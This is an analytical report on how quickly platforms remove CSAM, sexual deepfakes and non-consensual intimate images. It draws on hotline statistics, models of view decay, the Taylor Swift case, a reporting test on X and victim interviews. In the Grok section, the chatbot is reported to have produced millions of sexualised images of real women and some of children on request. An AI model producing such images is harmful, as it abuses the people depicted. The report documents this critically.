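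Forums are one reason removal is slow. They accounted for 62 per cent of reports to INHOPE's hotlines in 2025, more than double their share a year earlier. INHOPE's *Webinar recap launch of the 2025 annual report* describes forum operators who archive their content and relaunch it with a new host in another country immediately after a takedown. The hotline then records a completed removal and a new address, although the child's image is back online.

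Little CSAM is hosted in Britain, where hosts cooperate closely with a hotline. Only 951 of the addresses that the IWF acted on in 2025, or 0.30 per cent, were on British servers, according to Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content hosted*. The IWF credits Britain's stronger removal system. That is plausible, but offenders may also avoid British hosts, and the count does not measure how quickly those 951 addresses came down.

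None of these removal times separates AI-generated material from photographs. The IWF makes that distinction when it counts images and videos, and its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) notes that many AI-generated images look indistinguishable from photographs. Where both are illegal, the distinction may make little difference to a host that acts on a hotline's notice. In countries that don't clearly ban synthetic CSAM, a host has an extra reason to delay or refuse removal.

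Several national hotlines publish the share of content they got removed instead of the time it took. The Irish Internet Hotline's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a removal rate of 98 per cent for all illegal content and 99.6 per cent for CSAM. The German internet industry association eco reported a rate of 98.58 per cent worldwide for 2025, and 100 per cent for content on German servers. These rates show that reported content is usually removed eventually, but they can stay high while removal gets slower. This happened in Germany, where removal took significantly longer than before, according to heise online's *Illegal content on the internet*. The article also reports that distributors used various tricks to make the reported content hard for others to find.

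## How delay turns into views and copies

Illegal intimate images on TikTok stayed online for an average of six days in 2024. Social media posts get most of their attention soon after they appear, so an hour's delay at the start of that period usually lets far more people see the image than an hour's delay at the end. The difference depends on how fast attention fades and how many viewers pass the image on.

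### The view half-life

A simple model gives each post a half-life, h, which is the time it takes to collect half of all the views it would get if nobody removed it. Over the next h hours it collects half of what is left, and so on. If the platform removes the post T hours after it went up, then

share of views before removal = 1 − 2^(−T/h)

If views have a half-life of six hours, a post removed after three hours has already had 29 per cent of the views it would have had if left up, and a post removed after 48 hours has had 99.6 per cent. With a half-life of 24 hours, the shares are 8 and 75 per cent.

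In the six-hour case, the first hour brings 11 per cent of all views, the 24th hour 0.8 per cent and the 48th hour 0.05 per cent. Cutting takedown time from 48 hours to 24 therefore prevents only another 6 per cent of all views, while cutting it from 24 hours to three prevents a further 64 per cent. To prevent 90 per cent of views, a platform would have to remove the content within 55 minutes of posting.

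Half-lives vary enormously between platforms. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite estimates that run from 24 minutes on Twitter, now X, to several months on Pinterest. Those estimates describe how quickly people react to posts, and views may fade at a different pace. If the two do move together, the model gives these shares of views before removal:

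| Half-life | Removal after 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes (Twitter) | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 105 minutes (Facebook) | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 hours (example above) | 29% | 94% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 20 hours (Instagram) | 10% | 56% | 81% | 99.7% |
| 24 hours (LinkedIn) | 8% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 8.8 days (YouTube) | 1% | 8% | 15% | 42% |

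All these times run from posting, not from the first report.

Average delay is also a poor guide to exposure in this model. Suppose one platform removes every post after 24 hours, while another removes half its posts after one hour and half after 47 hours. Both average 24 hours. With a six-hour half-life, the first platform prevents 6 per cent of views and the second prevents 45 per cent, because its quick removals prevent so many.

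The model leaves out resharing, which gives the image a new audience each time, and recommendation software, which can show a little-seen post to thousands of strangers days after it went up. It also assumes that removal ends the spread, although anyone who saved the image can post it again.

A page on a pornographic website may get a small but steady number of visitors from search engines, so each day online brings about as many views as the one before. If a page draws ten visitors a day, removing it after a month still prevents 92 per cent of the first year's visits. Even late removal is therefore more worthwhile on such a site than on a fast-moving feed.

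### How much engagement Facebook's removals prevented

Real posts fade less neatly than those in the model. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) followed public Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian to see how much difference removal made. They tracked more than 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages between 17 June and 1 August 2023, checking the English pages every six hours and the others every two, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025).

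The median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement, meaning likes, shares, comments and other reactions. After 48 hours, posts had collected 83.5 per cent of their engagement. If the remaining engagement had halved every three hours, that figure would have been above 99.9 per cent. The two statistics may average over posts in different ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that engagement starts fast, then slows and continues for a long time. Removing a post on the third day would still prevent some engagement, but much less than removing it in the first few hours.

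Edelson and colleagues measured what removal achieved by training a model to predict a post's eventual engagement, then comparing the prediction with what the post had received by the time it disappeared. They call the difference prevented dissemination. It was 24 to 30 per cent of the predicted engagement, so posts had already received at least 70 per cent of that engagement before Facebook acted.

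This result probably slightly understates Facebook's performance, because checks every six hours can miss the quickest removals, which are also the most useful. Most of the removed posts were some kind of spam, and the researchers did not establish why each one disappeared. Facebook may handle a reported nude image more urgently than clickbait.

Attention was also very uneven, with the top 1 per cent of English posts drawing 58 per cent of all engagement on English pages. A platform that reviews reports in order of arrival may spend most of its effort on posts that hardly anyone will see, while the few that reach large audiences keep spreading.

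### Resharing and chains of posts

When people pass an image on, early removal also prevents the copies that would have come from later viewers, and the copies of those copies. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled this with a self-exciting process, a method in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while. They treat harmful posts rather like infections. If each post directly prompts n others on average, and each of those prompts n more, the expected length of the whole chain, counting the original, is

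1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

provided n is less than 1. Removing every post in the chain after a delay Δ lowers n to some smaller number, n(Δ), because each post has less time to prompt others. The harm reduction is then

1 − (1 − n)/(1 − n(Δ))

The researchers estimated n and the half-life from two sets of Twitter posts from the second half of 2022. One set had 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam, and the other had 278,899 posts about "America first" politics. They then asked what effect removing posts 24 hours after posting would have.

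For #climatescam, the typical n was 0.75 and the half-life was seven and a half minutes. Schneider and Rizoiu used a power law, a curve with a long tail, and by their formula about 14 per cent of a post's direct reactions were still to come after 24 hours. If the half-life had stayed constant, virtually none would have been left to prevent. Removal at 24 hours cuts n from 0.75 to about 0.65 and the expected chain from 4 posts to 2.8, a reduction of 29 per cent.

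The "America first" posts had a longer half-life, 14 minutes, but a lower n of 0.44. Their chain was already short, and removal after 24 hours reduced it by only 13 per cent. A platform would have had to remove those posts within 2.2 hours to achieve a 20 per cent reduction, but could have taken more than a day to achieve the same reduction for #climatescam.

Even fairly late removal may be worthwhile for the content that spreads most, because a post with many descendants has more future copies to prevent. Schneider and Rizoiu suggest using their estimates to direct human reviewers towards posts with an n above 0.8, where removal can prevent more than half the harm.

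Their calculation favors platforms because it assumes that moderators remove every harmful follow-up post after the same delay as the original. But the student whose image has spread to five accounts may have to find and report each copy herself. The model also counts posts that join a discussion, and many replies to a deepfake contain no copy of the picture. To apply the model to intimate images, researchers would need to estimate n from reposts of those images, and neither hashtag provides that data.

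### A simulated network

Truong and colleagues simulated a whole social network. They started from follower links among Twitter users who had shared news articles, excluded likely bots, and cut the network down to a closely connected core of 10,006 accounts with an average of about 180 followers. At every step, an account may post something new, reshare a message from its feed or do nothing. It tends to reshare messages that are appealing, recent and popular.

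In the simulation, about 1 per cent of new messages are illegal. Removal follows the exponential model with mean delay τ, so each illegal message has a 1 − exp(−1/τ) chance of being removed at every step. A removed message disappears from all feeds at once. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times without removal and 70 times at each of a range of delays, from two hours to 739 days. They measured prevalence (the share of users' feeds that was illegal), impressions (the number of times users saw illegal messages) and reach (the number of users who saw at least one).

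In the simulations, removal cut prevalence, reach and impressions by 95 to 100 per cent when the mean delay was under nine hours. At a mean delay of one day, it cut reach and impressions by only about 60 per cent. The effect on prevalence faded more slowly and was negligible once the mean delay exceeded about 46 days. Of the five platforms whose delays the researchers had measured, only TikTok and Facebook had mean delays shorter than that. Removal had close to zero simulated benefit for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube.

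The nine-hour figure may depend on how the simulation divides time. Each step seems to represent about one day, because Truong and colleagues set the accounts' activity per step from average daily posting on Twitter. If so, the simulation reveals little about what happens within the first day. With a mean delay of nine hours, 93 per cent of illegal messages are gone after a single step, before most followers have had a chance to reshare them. With a mean delay of one day, 63 per cent are gone, which is close to the 60 per cent cut in exposure. The results may therefore largely reflect how many messages survive the first step. Nine hours would be far too late on a service where posts get half their reactions within 24 minutes.

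The researchers also varied the shape of the network, the share of illegal messages and the concentration of illegal posting among a few accounts, and found no significant difference. Those tests used median delays of two and eight days, so they don't show what happens within hours.

### From news posts to sexual deepfakes

None of these three studies followed intimate images. All three found that early removal prevents much more than late removal, and this probably holds for sexual deepfakes on any feed that favours new posts. The exact percentages are less likely to apply.

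Truong and colleagues assume that illegal messages are as appealing as legal ones. They expect people to reshare CSAM only rarely, because nearly everyone condemns it and sharing it is a crime, so their model may overstate its spread through ordinary feeds. The model probably understates the spread of a fake nude of a famous singer. It also leaves out recommended posts from accounts that a user does not follow, which is how many strangers come across such images.

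A private person's case can be quite different. If classmates share a fake of a student in a group chat, everyone she knows may have seen it by that evening. That may be only about 200 views, too few for any platform to consider the image viral, and removing it the next morning prevents almost none of them. But removal could still keep an employer from finding the image when searching for her name a year later. A view count treats the employer's view the same as a stranger's.

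In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread across X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, citing The Verge, reports that one of the most prominent posts drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours before X removed it and suspended the account. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives a lower count of more than 27 million views in 19 hours. The outlets may have counted different posts or read the view counter at different times.

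Using the larger count, the post averaged about 2.6 million views an hour. If hourly views halved every six hours, the post had received 86 per cent of the views it would have received if left up, and removal prevented only about 7 million more. If they halved every 24 hours, it had received just 39 per cent, and removal prevented about 71 million. Outsiders can't tell which is closer without an hourly record of views. In both cases, removal after three hours would have limited the total to roughly 10 to 15 million.

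Neither estimate includes the copies. Other accounts reposted the images as people discussed them, and many of those posts stayed up after the original had gone. X's software made the problem worse by listing "Taylor Swift AI" as a trending topic in some regions. According to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*, anyone who searched for that phrase would find the images. Journalists at 404 Media had seen the same pictures in a Telegram group a day earlier, so deleting every copy on X would still have left copies elsewhere.

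The delay was seventeen hours even though Swift is one of the most famous women in the world and had many volunteers looking for the posts, advantages that few people share. Some of her fans said that their mass reporting brought the images down.

### Grok and the number of images online

The Swift episode involved a fairly small set of images that reached a huge audience, while the Grok episode two years later involved millions of images, most of which probably had small audiences. From late December 2025, X users could reply to a photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it or put her in a bikini. Grok posted the result publicly in the same thread.

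Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser used to need a separate tool, a copy of the source photo and somewhere to post the result. With Grok on X, a single reply could make the image and publish it with no gap in between. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, found that when people called on Grok in a reply, for any purpose, they were nearly always replying to somebody else's post, so the first people to see a fake may well have been the followers of the woman it depicted.

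Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January and used an AI tool to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classified 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. The group believed Grok had made 4.6 million images in total, so that share implies about 3 million sexualised images. The sample included 101 sexualised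 images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

With a sample that large, chance can shift the 3 million by only about 1 per cent. The estimate for children is less precise, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualized image matters much more than either margin. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the prompts. The 3 million therefore includes some images of invented people and some that users requested of themselves. Conger and colleagues used a different method, analysed 525,000 images, counted only those of women, and arrived at a cautious minimum of 1.8 million.

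Even so, the scale was new. MrDeepfakes hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the Center's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok produced that many images in under four hours.

On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, Engadget reports. By then they were between 7 and 17 days old. If X removed them at a constant rate, the mean time online was between 6 and 14 days. This is a rough estimate from about 100 images. It covers the category X had most reason to remove quickly, at a time when governments were already investigating. There is no comparable count for images of adults. Bouchaud found that most of the Grok content in a separate sample was still available on 2 January, but much of it was only a few days old.

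Even after X removed a post, the picture could remain available to anyone who had its direct web address. A monitor that checked only the post would have recorded a completed takedown.

**Posting rate and time online.** The number of abusive images on a service at any moment depends on how fast people add them as well as how long each one lasts. In the long run, if both are stable,

images online = images posted per day × mean days online

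Queueing theorists call this Little's law. For example, if 60 customers arrive at a shop each hour and stay for half an hour, the shop holds 30 customers on average.

Three million images in 11 days is about 273,000 a day. If each stayed up for six days, as the intimate images on TikTok did, the number online would settle at about 1.6 million. Under constant-rate removal, it would have reached only about 1.4 million by the eleventh day, when the burst ended. To keep the number down to 10,000 at the same posting rate, X would have had to remove images after an average of 53 minutes.

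Grok's total image output rose about fourteenfold in the nine days after Musk's post. If abusive images had increased equally, X would have needed to remove them fourteen times as fast to keep the number online from growing. A mean time online of six days would have had to fall to about ten hours.

Moderators might have coped with the volume. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates from before Musk bought Twitter that the company had about 1,500 moderators and that a moderator at a major platform handled 600 to 800 reports a day. At that pace, reviewing 273,000 images a day would take 340 to 460 moderators working full-time. Finding and reporting every image first would be harder. If each report took ten minutes, the people depicted and their helpers would have spent about 45,000 hours a day on reports. Lists of known hashes would have helped little because each picture was new.

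Cutting the posting rate avoids all this work. X limited Grok's image tools within X to paying users on about 9 January, and on 14 January it announced technical restrictions on editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of Grok's images in the last week of December and in fewer than 10 per cent by 13–14 January. Most of that fall must have come before the 14 January restrictions could take full effect. Some of it may also be due to users losing interest or moving to Grok's own app and website, where they could still make more explicit images than on X.

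The abuse continued. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image they could still retrieve. In about 3 per cent of these, a user explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok complied. The Center's 65 per cent is based on a much broader definition, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement.

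The share may also be too low. The researchers could not retrieve the pictures from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Abusive images are especially likely to be missing. If all the missing pictures were abusive, the true share would be nearly 6 per cent.

Of the 839 users whose requests led to the confirmed cases, 170 had more than one case, and together they accounted for 56 per cent of the total. Nine users accounted for a fifth. If X had suspended those nine before their first request, and they had not returned under other names, it would have prevented that share of the abusive images in the sample without anyone having to report them.

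## How the reporting route affects removal speed

On X in 2024, the choice of reporting form could determine whether a synthetic nude image was removed quickly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nudes of invented women, then reported half as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours but none of the others during the three weeks they were monitored. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test since the 48-hour rule took effect in May 2026.

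### The test on X

The researchers generated pictures of five women, each naked from the waist up with her face visible. All the women were white and apparently in their mid-20s to mid-30s. The researchers posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, using popular pornography hashtags. They reported the posts from five accounts through X's copyright form and those from the other five through its form for non-consensual nudity. They reported each post separately to make it more likely that different reviewers, or separate runs of the software, would handle the reports.

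The nudity reports were filed 10 to 12 days after the images were posted, and the copyright reports 17 to 19 days after, to give X time to find the images unprompted. X found none of them, which is not very surprising, since it allows consensual adult nudity.

The quickest copyright removal took about 13 hours, and the average was 20.3 hours. X removed all the reported copies of any one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five separate decisions. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the form made no difference and X was going to remove the pictures from five of the ten accounts anyway, the probability that those five would be exactly the copyright group is 1 in 252. The result for the nudity form is less precise, because a form that worked 11 per cent of the time would still produce no removals from 25 independent reports about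 once in 20 tries.

X temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and emailed them the complaint. It did not penalize or message the five accounts in the nudity group, although its policy was to immediately and permanently suspend the original poster of such material.

Before the main test, the researchers found that a copyright report on one post did not remove a duplicate, even when the same account had posted both. A short copyright message also failed. X asked for more information, so the researchers added formal legal statements to the later reports.

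**Ethical safeguards.** The researchers ran every invented face through a facial-recognition service and reverse image searches to check that it matched no real person. They chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures. They did not promote the posts, which averaged eight views over three weeks and drew no likes, reposts or comments.

Li and colleagues' university review board decided that their study fell outside its rules because it had no human subjects. They take this as a sign that researchers cannot rely on such boards alone for ethical guidance. They also acknowledge that models used to make sexual deepfakes are often trained on images of people who never agreed to it. Filing copyright claims for invented women was another compromise, which they defend by comparing the claims to the fake profiles researchers have used to test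 hiring websites for discrimination. They estimate that their 25 notices added about 0.017 per cent to X's yearly load.

The low view counts protected the public but made the test unlike a viral case. X had removed a prominent deepfake of Taylor Swift within a day, so it acted on at least some complaints about nude images. The test shows what happened when one unknown person complained about a post that hardly anyone had seen, which is closer to the student's situation than to Swift's.

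### Legal liability and other explanations

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the law. In a University of Michigan interview for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li says, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." *New Research Highlights X's Failures in Removing Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Iyer, 2024) explains that under the DMCA, copyright holders cannot hold a platform liable for what its users post if it removes the material when they send a notice. In 2024 no federal law required platforms to remove intimate images of adults, and another US law, Section 230, shielded them from most claims over users' posts. X therefore took a legal risk if it ignored a copyright notice, but very little if it ignored a complaint about nudity.

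The difference in legal force is a plausible explanation, but the most serious rival explanation is probably the identification requirement. The nudity form asked for official identification and the copyright form did not, and the paper does not explain what the researchers supplied for women who don't exist. If X set aside every report without convincing identification, all 25 nudity reports would have failed for that reason, and a real person with a passport might have done better.

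The copyright complaints were also easier to judge. Each included a link to an original, so a reviewer or a program could compare the two pictures. The nudity complaints said in three short sentences that the picture showed the sender, who did not consent and wanted it removed. Somebody at X would have had to decide whether to believe this, when the post had the same hashtags as ordinary pornography.

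X may also have had more staff or better software for copyright complaints. The batches suggest an organised process, which either people or software could have run. Volume is unlikely to explain the difference. X received more than 150,000 copyright notices in 2021, according to Li and colleagues. Harlan and colleagues cite X's own count of 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024, which is about the same yearly rate. X may also have ranked nudity complaints by how many people had seen the post but handled every copyright notice, in which case posts with eight views would have stayed at the bottom of the list.

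Better staffing fits the researchers' explanation fairly well, because a company that fears copyright lawsuits has a reason to pay for a fast process. But a new law would not remove the identification requirement or the difficulty of judging consent.

Removal can be slow even when the law requires it. Many websites leave pages up for weeks after a copyright notice. Of the three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked, one appears to honour neither copyright notices nor TAKE IT DOWN Act requests. Another generally seems to comply and keeps a list of performers and publishers who have asked it not to host their material. The third, 4chan, explains how to send both kinds of request, but its posts disappear within days anyway, probably before a request can make much difference.

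The law seems to speed up removal mainly where a company expects consequences for ignoring it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told the online publication Indicator that platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, may face few consequences for not complying with the new Act. If so, the 2024 copyright results could overstate how well X will handle requests under the 48-hour rule.

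A new test could separate some of these explanations. X now has a reporting option for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so researchers could report matched images through that option and as ordinary nudity complaints, with the same wording and identification. If only the reports under the Act led to removal, the law would be the likely reason. If both kinds did, X might have improved its handling of nudity reports since 2024.

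### Why copyright rarely helps people in deepfakes

A woman whose former partner posts her nude selfie can send a copyright notice because she took the picture, but a woman shown in a deepfake usually can't. If the deepfake was made from a photo she took herself, she might argue that it copies that photo. The argument would be weaker if the software used only her face. If a friend took the photo, any copyright claim would belong to the friend.

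On its copyright form, X also asks for a link to the original work, and a fake nude has no original. In the researchers' notices, the sender declared under penalty of perjury that she was authorised to act for the copyright owner, and acknowledged that anyone who knowingly makes a false claim may have to pay damages and legal fees. Somebody who used the same method to remove a real deepfake would be taking a legal risk.

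The form also requires her full name, email address and street address, which X passes on to the account that posted the image. The test accounts received these details by email. A stranger who found her face online probably doesn't already know where she lives, though an abusive former partner may. She could pay a specialist service to handle the claim, but Li and colleagues note that many people cannot afford one.

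Most of the people who needed the faster route therefore could not use it, or would have put themselves in danger by using it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act removes the ownership problem by giving the person depicted the right to request removal.

### What a person must do before the clock starts

None of the time the student spends before a platform receives a valid request counts towards the 48 hours.

A victim must find the image before she can report it, and it may be somewhere she would never look. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used a custom search engine to search 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found live, manipulated sexual imagery of eight members, all women. They criticise EU rules for leaving the people depicted to do this kind of searching themselves.

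RAINN's *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online* advises people to start by saving evidence. This is sensible, since the post may disappear or the police may want a record, but it takes time and forces people to look at the image again.

*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, by Qiwei and colleagues, is based on interviews with 13 people in the United States between April and August 2025. Qiwei also led the test on X. One participant's nude photos had been stolen in a Snapchat breach. The participant no longer had copies, so had to find the photos on an abusive website and submit screenshots to report them. Another participant had deleted abusive messages on Discord because she could not bear to revisit them, and so lost what she needed for a report. On Reddit, she could not report the man who was threatening her because she had repeatedly blocked and unblocked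 him.

Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 May and 19 May 2026, when the 48-hour rule took effect. It found a way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. On five of the 16, it found no link that worked for people without an account, though two of those companies said they would offer a route from 19 May. Some forms were hard to find through a search engine. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, who found that ads for paid removal services could push the free forms down the results.

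Harlan and colleagues found that all seven services they examined had at least one reporting route for people without an account. The services differed considerably in where they put this option and in how well they accommodated people who had not logged in.

| Service | Where the option appears | Reporting without an account | What the company says about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Under "Bullying, harassment or abuse" or "Adult content" | Separate form | A team will review "as quickly as possible" |
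| TikTok | Under "Violence or abuse" and "Sexual content" | Separate form | It will review the report, with no time given |
| X | Under "Private or Non-Consensual Content" | Possible | It will reply after "a few days" |
| Snapchat | "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes" | Possible, but omitting a username may limit the investigation | Nothing specific |
| Reddit | Main categories for intimate media and for the Act | Possible, but Reddit prefers logged-in reports and refuses screenshots | Nothing specific |
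| Google Search | "It shows a sexual image of me" | Possible, but Google suggests signing in for faster help | Nothing specific |

Snapchat's wording about leaked nudes fits a stolen photo better than a deepfake, because with a deepfake no real nude was leaked. Snapchat asks people to report both in the app and through its web form, and says doing both helps it respond better. Facebook and Instagram also have more than one reporting route, but don't explain whether any of them leads to a quicker review.

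Most of the reporting menus let users choose only one category. Somebody stole erotic photos from one of the 13 interviewees, impersonated them on Instagram and used a private website to solicit their followers for sex. The interviewee could have reported impersonation, harassment or sexual content, and searched online to find out which was most likely to work. They then asked 10 to 15 friends to report the account too, and reported it themselves every day until Instagram disabled it for three days.

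Distress in the moment is only part of what makes reporting difficult. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which volunteers who tried to report this kind of abuse also ran into obstacles and worked inefficiently.

Choosing the wrong reporting route could delay removal by days. Suppose the student finds the fake on a Monday evening and reports it at once under "adult content", but nothing happens. On Saturday evening a friend shows her the platform's separate form for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. She fills it in, and the image is gone by Monday evening. She has waited a week, but the platform can record a response time of 48 hours if it treats only the second report as a valid request.

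A 2022 study by the British domestic abuse charity Refuge, which Harlan and colleagues cite, found that more than half of the people who reported intimate image abuse never heard back from the platform. It also found that 41 per cent had reported the same content more than three times to get an answer.

Reposts create even more work. The participant whose photos came from the Snapchat breach filled in Google's removal form four to six times, every two to three days, because the websites kept reuploading the pictures. Sometimes a photo disappeared for only 24 hours. If Google took 48 hours to process each request and the picture came back 24 hours after each removal, searchers could find it two-thirds of the time, even though Google had always met a 48-hour deadline.

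Each website also has its own reporting form. One woman told Qiwei and colleagues that as soon as she had mastered one website's form, her pictures would appear on another site.

Three of the 13 participants could stop reporting within a day. Seven needed between several months and three years, two were still reporting when interviewed, and one gave no figure. These periods measure how long each person had to keep dealing with platforms, not how long removal took, and some participants had stopped looking for new copies. The people in the three quickest cases were all under 18 at the time. Platforms may have acted faster because they treated those images as CSAM, but three cases from 2011, 2013 and 2018 are weak evidence for that.

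The interviews took place before the 48-hour rule came into force and covered only people who had at least started a report. The many who give up earlier or never begin would also be absent from a platform's response times. Every survivor in the SVPA study who formally reported abuse found the experience overwhelmingly negative, so people who know how others have fared have reason to hesitate.

### Reports by hotlines and trusted flaggers

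Someone with more experience can take over part of the reporting. The TAKE IT DOWN Act allows an authorised representative to file the removal request. In the EU, reports from expert organisations with trusted-flagger status get priority, although the DSA sets no fixed number of hours for handling them. A helpline should save time by choosing the right form and describing the violation in terms that moderators recognise, but it could lose some time while its staff assess the case.

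There is little direct evidence that platforms handle these reports faster. Harlan and colleagues recommend that platforms treat victim-support organisations as trusted flaggers, but give no removal times to show how much this would help. The EU's transparency database is an unreliable basis for comparison because Snapchat's entries for trusted flaggers are implausible. Expert reports don't guarantee quick removal either, since most of the web addresses that INHOPE's hotlines dealt with stayed up for more than a week.

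The interviews by Qiwei and colleagues offer some indirect support. Only a few participants had lawyers, but platforms responded much more readily when a lawyer stepped in. But one lawyer still needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to make Instagram reveal who had been sending a client's intimate photos to people she knew. A lawyer's letter carries a threat to sue, so a helpline without that threat might not get the same response.

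Researchers could measure how much a helpline's status speeds up removal by adapting the test on X. A helpline and an ordinary user would report matched images of invented people on the same day, and the researchers would compare the removal times. The helpline would have to agree to send false reports, which might damage the trust that makes its real ones effective.

Many people never reach a helpline. Only four of the seven services in the Harvard comparison mentioned the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a 24-hour American helpline for this kind of abuse. X listed no support organisations. Even support organisations can have difficulty reporting cases to messaging services. In an article that appears to concern Nigeria, SecurityBrief Asia reports that these organisations had no effective channel for escalating cases to messaging services.

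## Reviewing reports quickly without removing lawful content

To decide whether to remove a reported image, a platform's reviewer must determine whether it is intimate, whether it shows the person named in the report, whether that person agreed to its publication, and whether the report is honest. Software can do much of the checking for nudity and identity, but consent and the report's honesty depend mostly on facts outside the image.

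### What a reviewer has to decide

Software recognises plain nudity well, but the legal test can be different. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that bikini and lingerie pictures technically fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of an intimate image. People will surely report them under the Act anyway, because many of Grok's pictures were like this. The platform then has to check whether its own rules forbid them.

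Software could check the identity of the person reporting by comparing a photo of them with the face in the image. This suits deepfakes, where the face is usually the only real part. But it means asking a distressed person for a photo or an identity document, and it fails if the image doesn't show a face.

Consent is harder to judge because the same photo can be lawful on one page and abusive on another. A woman may have let her partner take a nude picture without agreeing that he could publish it, and the picture looks the same whether or not she agreed. *Hey Platforms* acknowledges that requiring the people depicted to file every request burdens them, but argues that a platform has no other way to be sure an image isn't consensual adult pornography.

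A service that bans all nudity can remove a nude image under its own rules without checking whether the person shown consented. Indicator found that TikTok's online form lets people request the removal of explicit deepfakes whether or not the person shown is believed to have consented. Skipping the consent check saves time, but it also removes some synthetic images made with consent. X can't skip the check for every nude image because it allows consensual adult nudity.

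Software can check whether a report is complete, but not whether it is true. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a valid request under the Act needs only a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a short statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image was shared without consent. Someone making a false report can supply all four. Software can also flag an account that sends hundreds of requests, but an honest helpline might send that many too.

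Many bad requests are probably misdirected rather than malicious. In the first six months after Microsoft opened a form for reporting intimate images in 2015, it received 537 requests and accepted 338. Windows Central's *Here's how Microsoft's crackdown on 'revenge porn' is going so far* reports that Microsoft refused the others largely because they were not about such images. A reviewer can reject those requests at a glance, but a false claim about a real nude photo takes much longer to investigate.

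### What a review saves and what it costs

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests, 950 about abusive images and 50 about lawful content. If it removes everything, it takes down 50 lawful items and leaves no abusive images up. If its reviewers instead refuse 80 per cent of the requests about lawful content, but also 2 per cent of the valid ones, it takes down 10 lawful items and leaves 19 abusive images up.

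The review makes 29 mistakes, compared with 50 from removing everything. It keeps up 40 lawful items that would otherwise be removed, but it also leaves up 19 abusive images, a ratio of about two to one. Anyone who thinks leaving up a fake nude is more than about twice as bad as removing a lawful post should therefore prefer to remove everything.

That conclusion depends heavily on how many requests target lawful content. With equally accurate reviewers, the figures are:

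| Requests against lawful content, out of 1,000 | Lawful items the review spares | Abusive images it leaves up | Items spared per abusive image left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 240 | 14 | 17 |

Only the platforms know what share of reports about intimate images are false. For a rough comparison, YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6 per cent of the removal requests sent through its public copyright form in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership.

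The table also leaves out review time. If each review takes a day, the 931 abusive images that the reviewers remove in the 50-item case stay up a day longer than they would under automatic removal. On a fast-moving feed, that delay could do more harm than the 19 wrong refusals.

### Why a short deadline may favour removal

Critics of short deadlines worry that platforms will skip the review, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act penalizes them for wrongly refusing removal requests but not for removing lawful content. A platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, Hindi reports. If regulators treated each of the 19 wrong refusals as a violation, the platform could owe about $1 million, but it would owe no such penalty for removing the 50 lawful items.

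WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains that under the Act, a platform is not liable for removing lawful material in good faith if the material reasonably appeared to be a non-consensual intimate image. Because of that condition, a platform that deletes a news article with no nude picture in it should have less protection.

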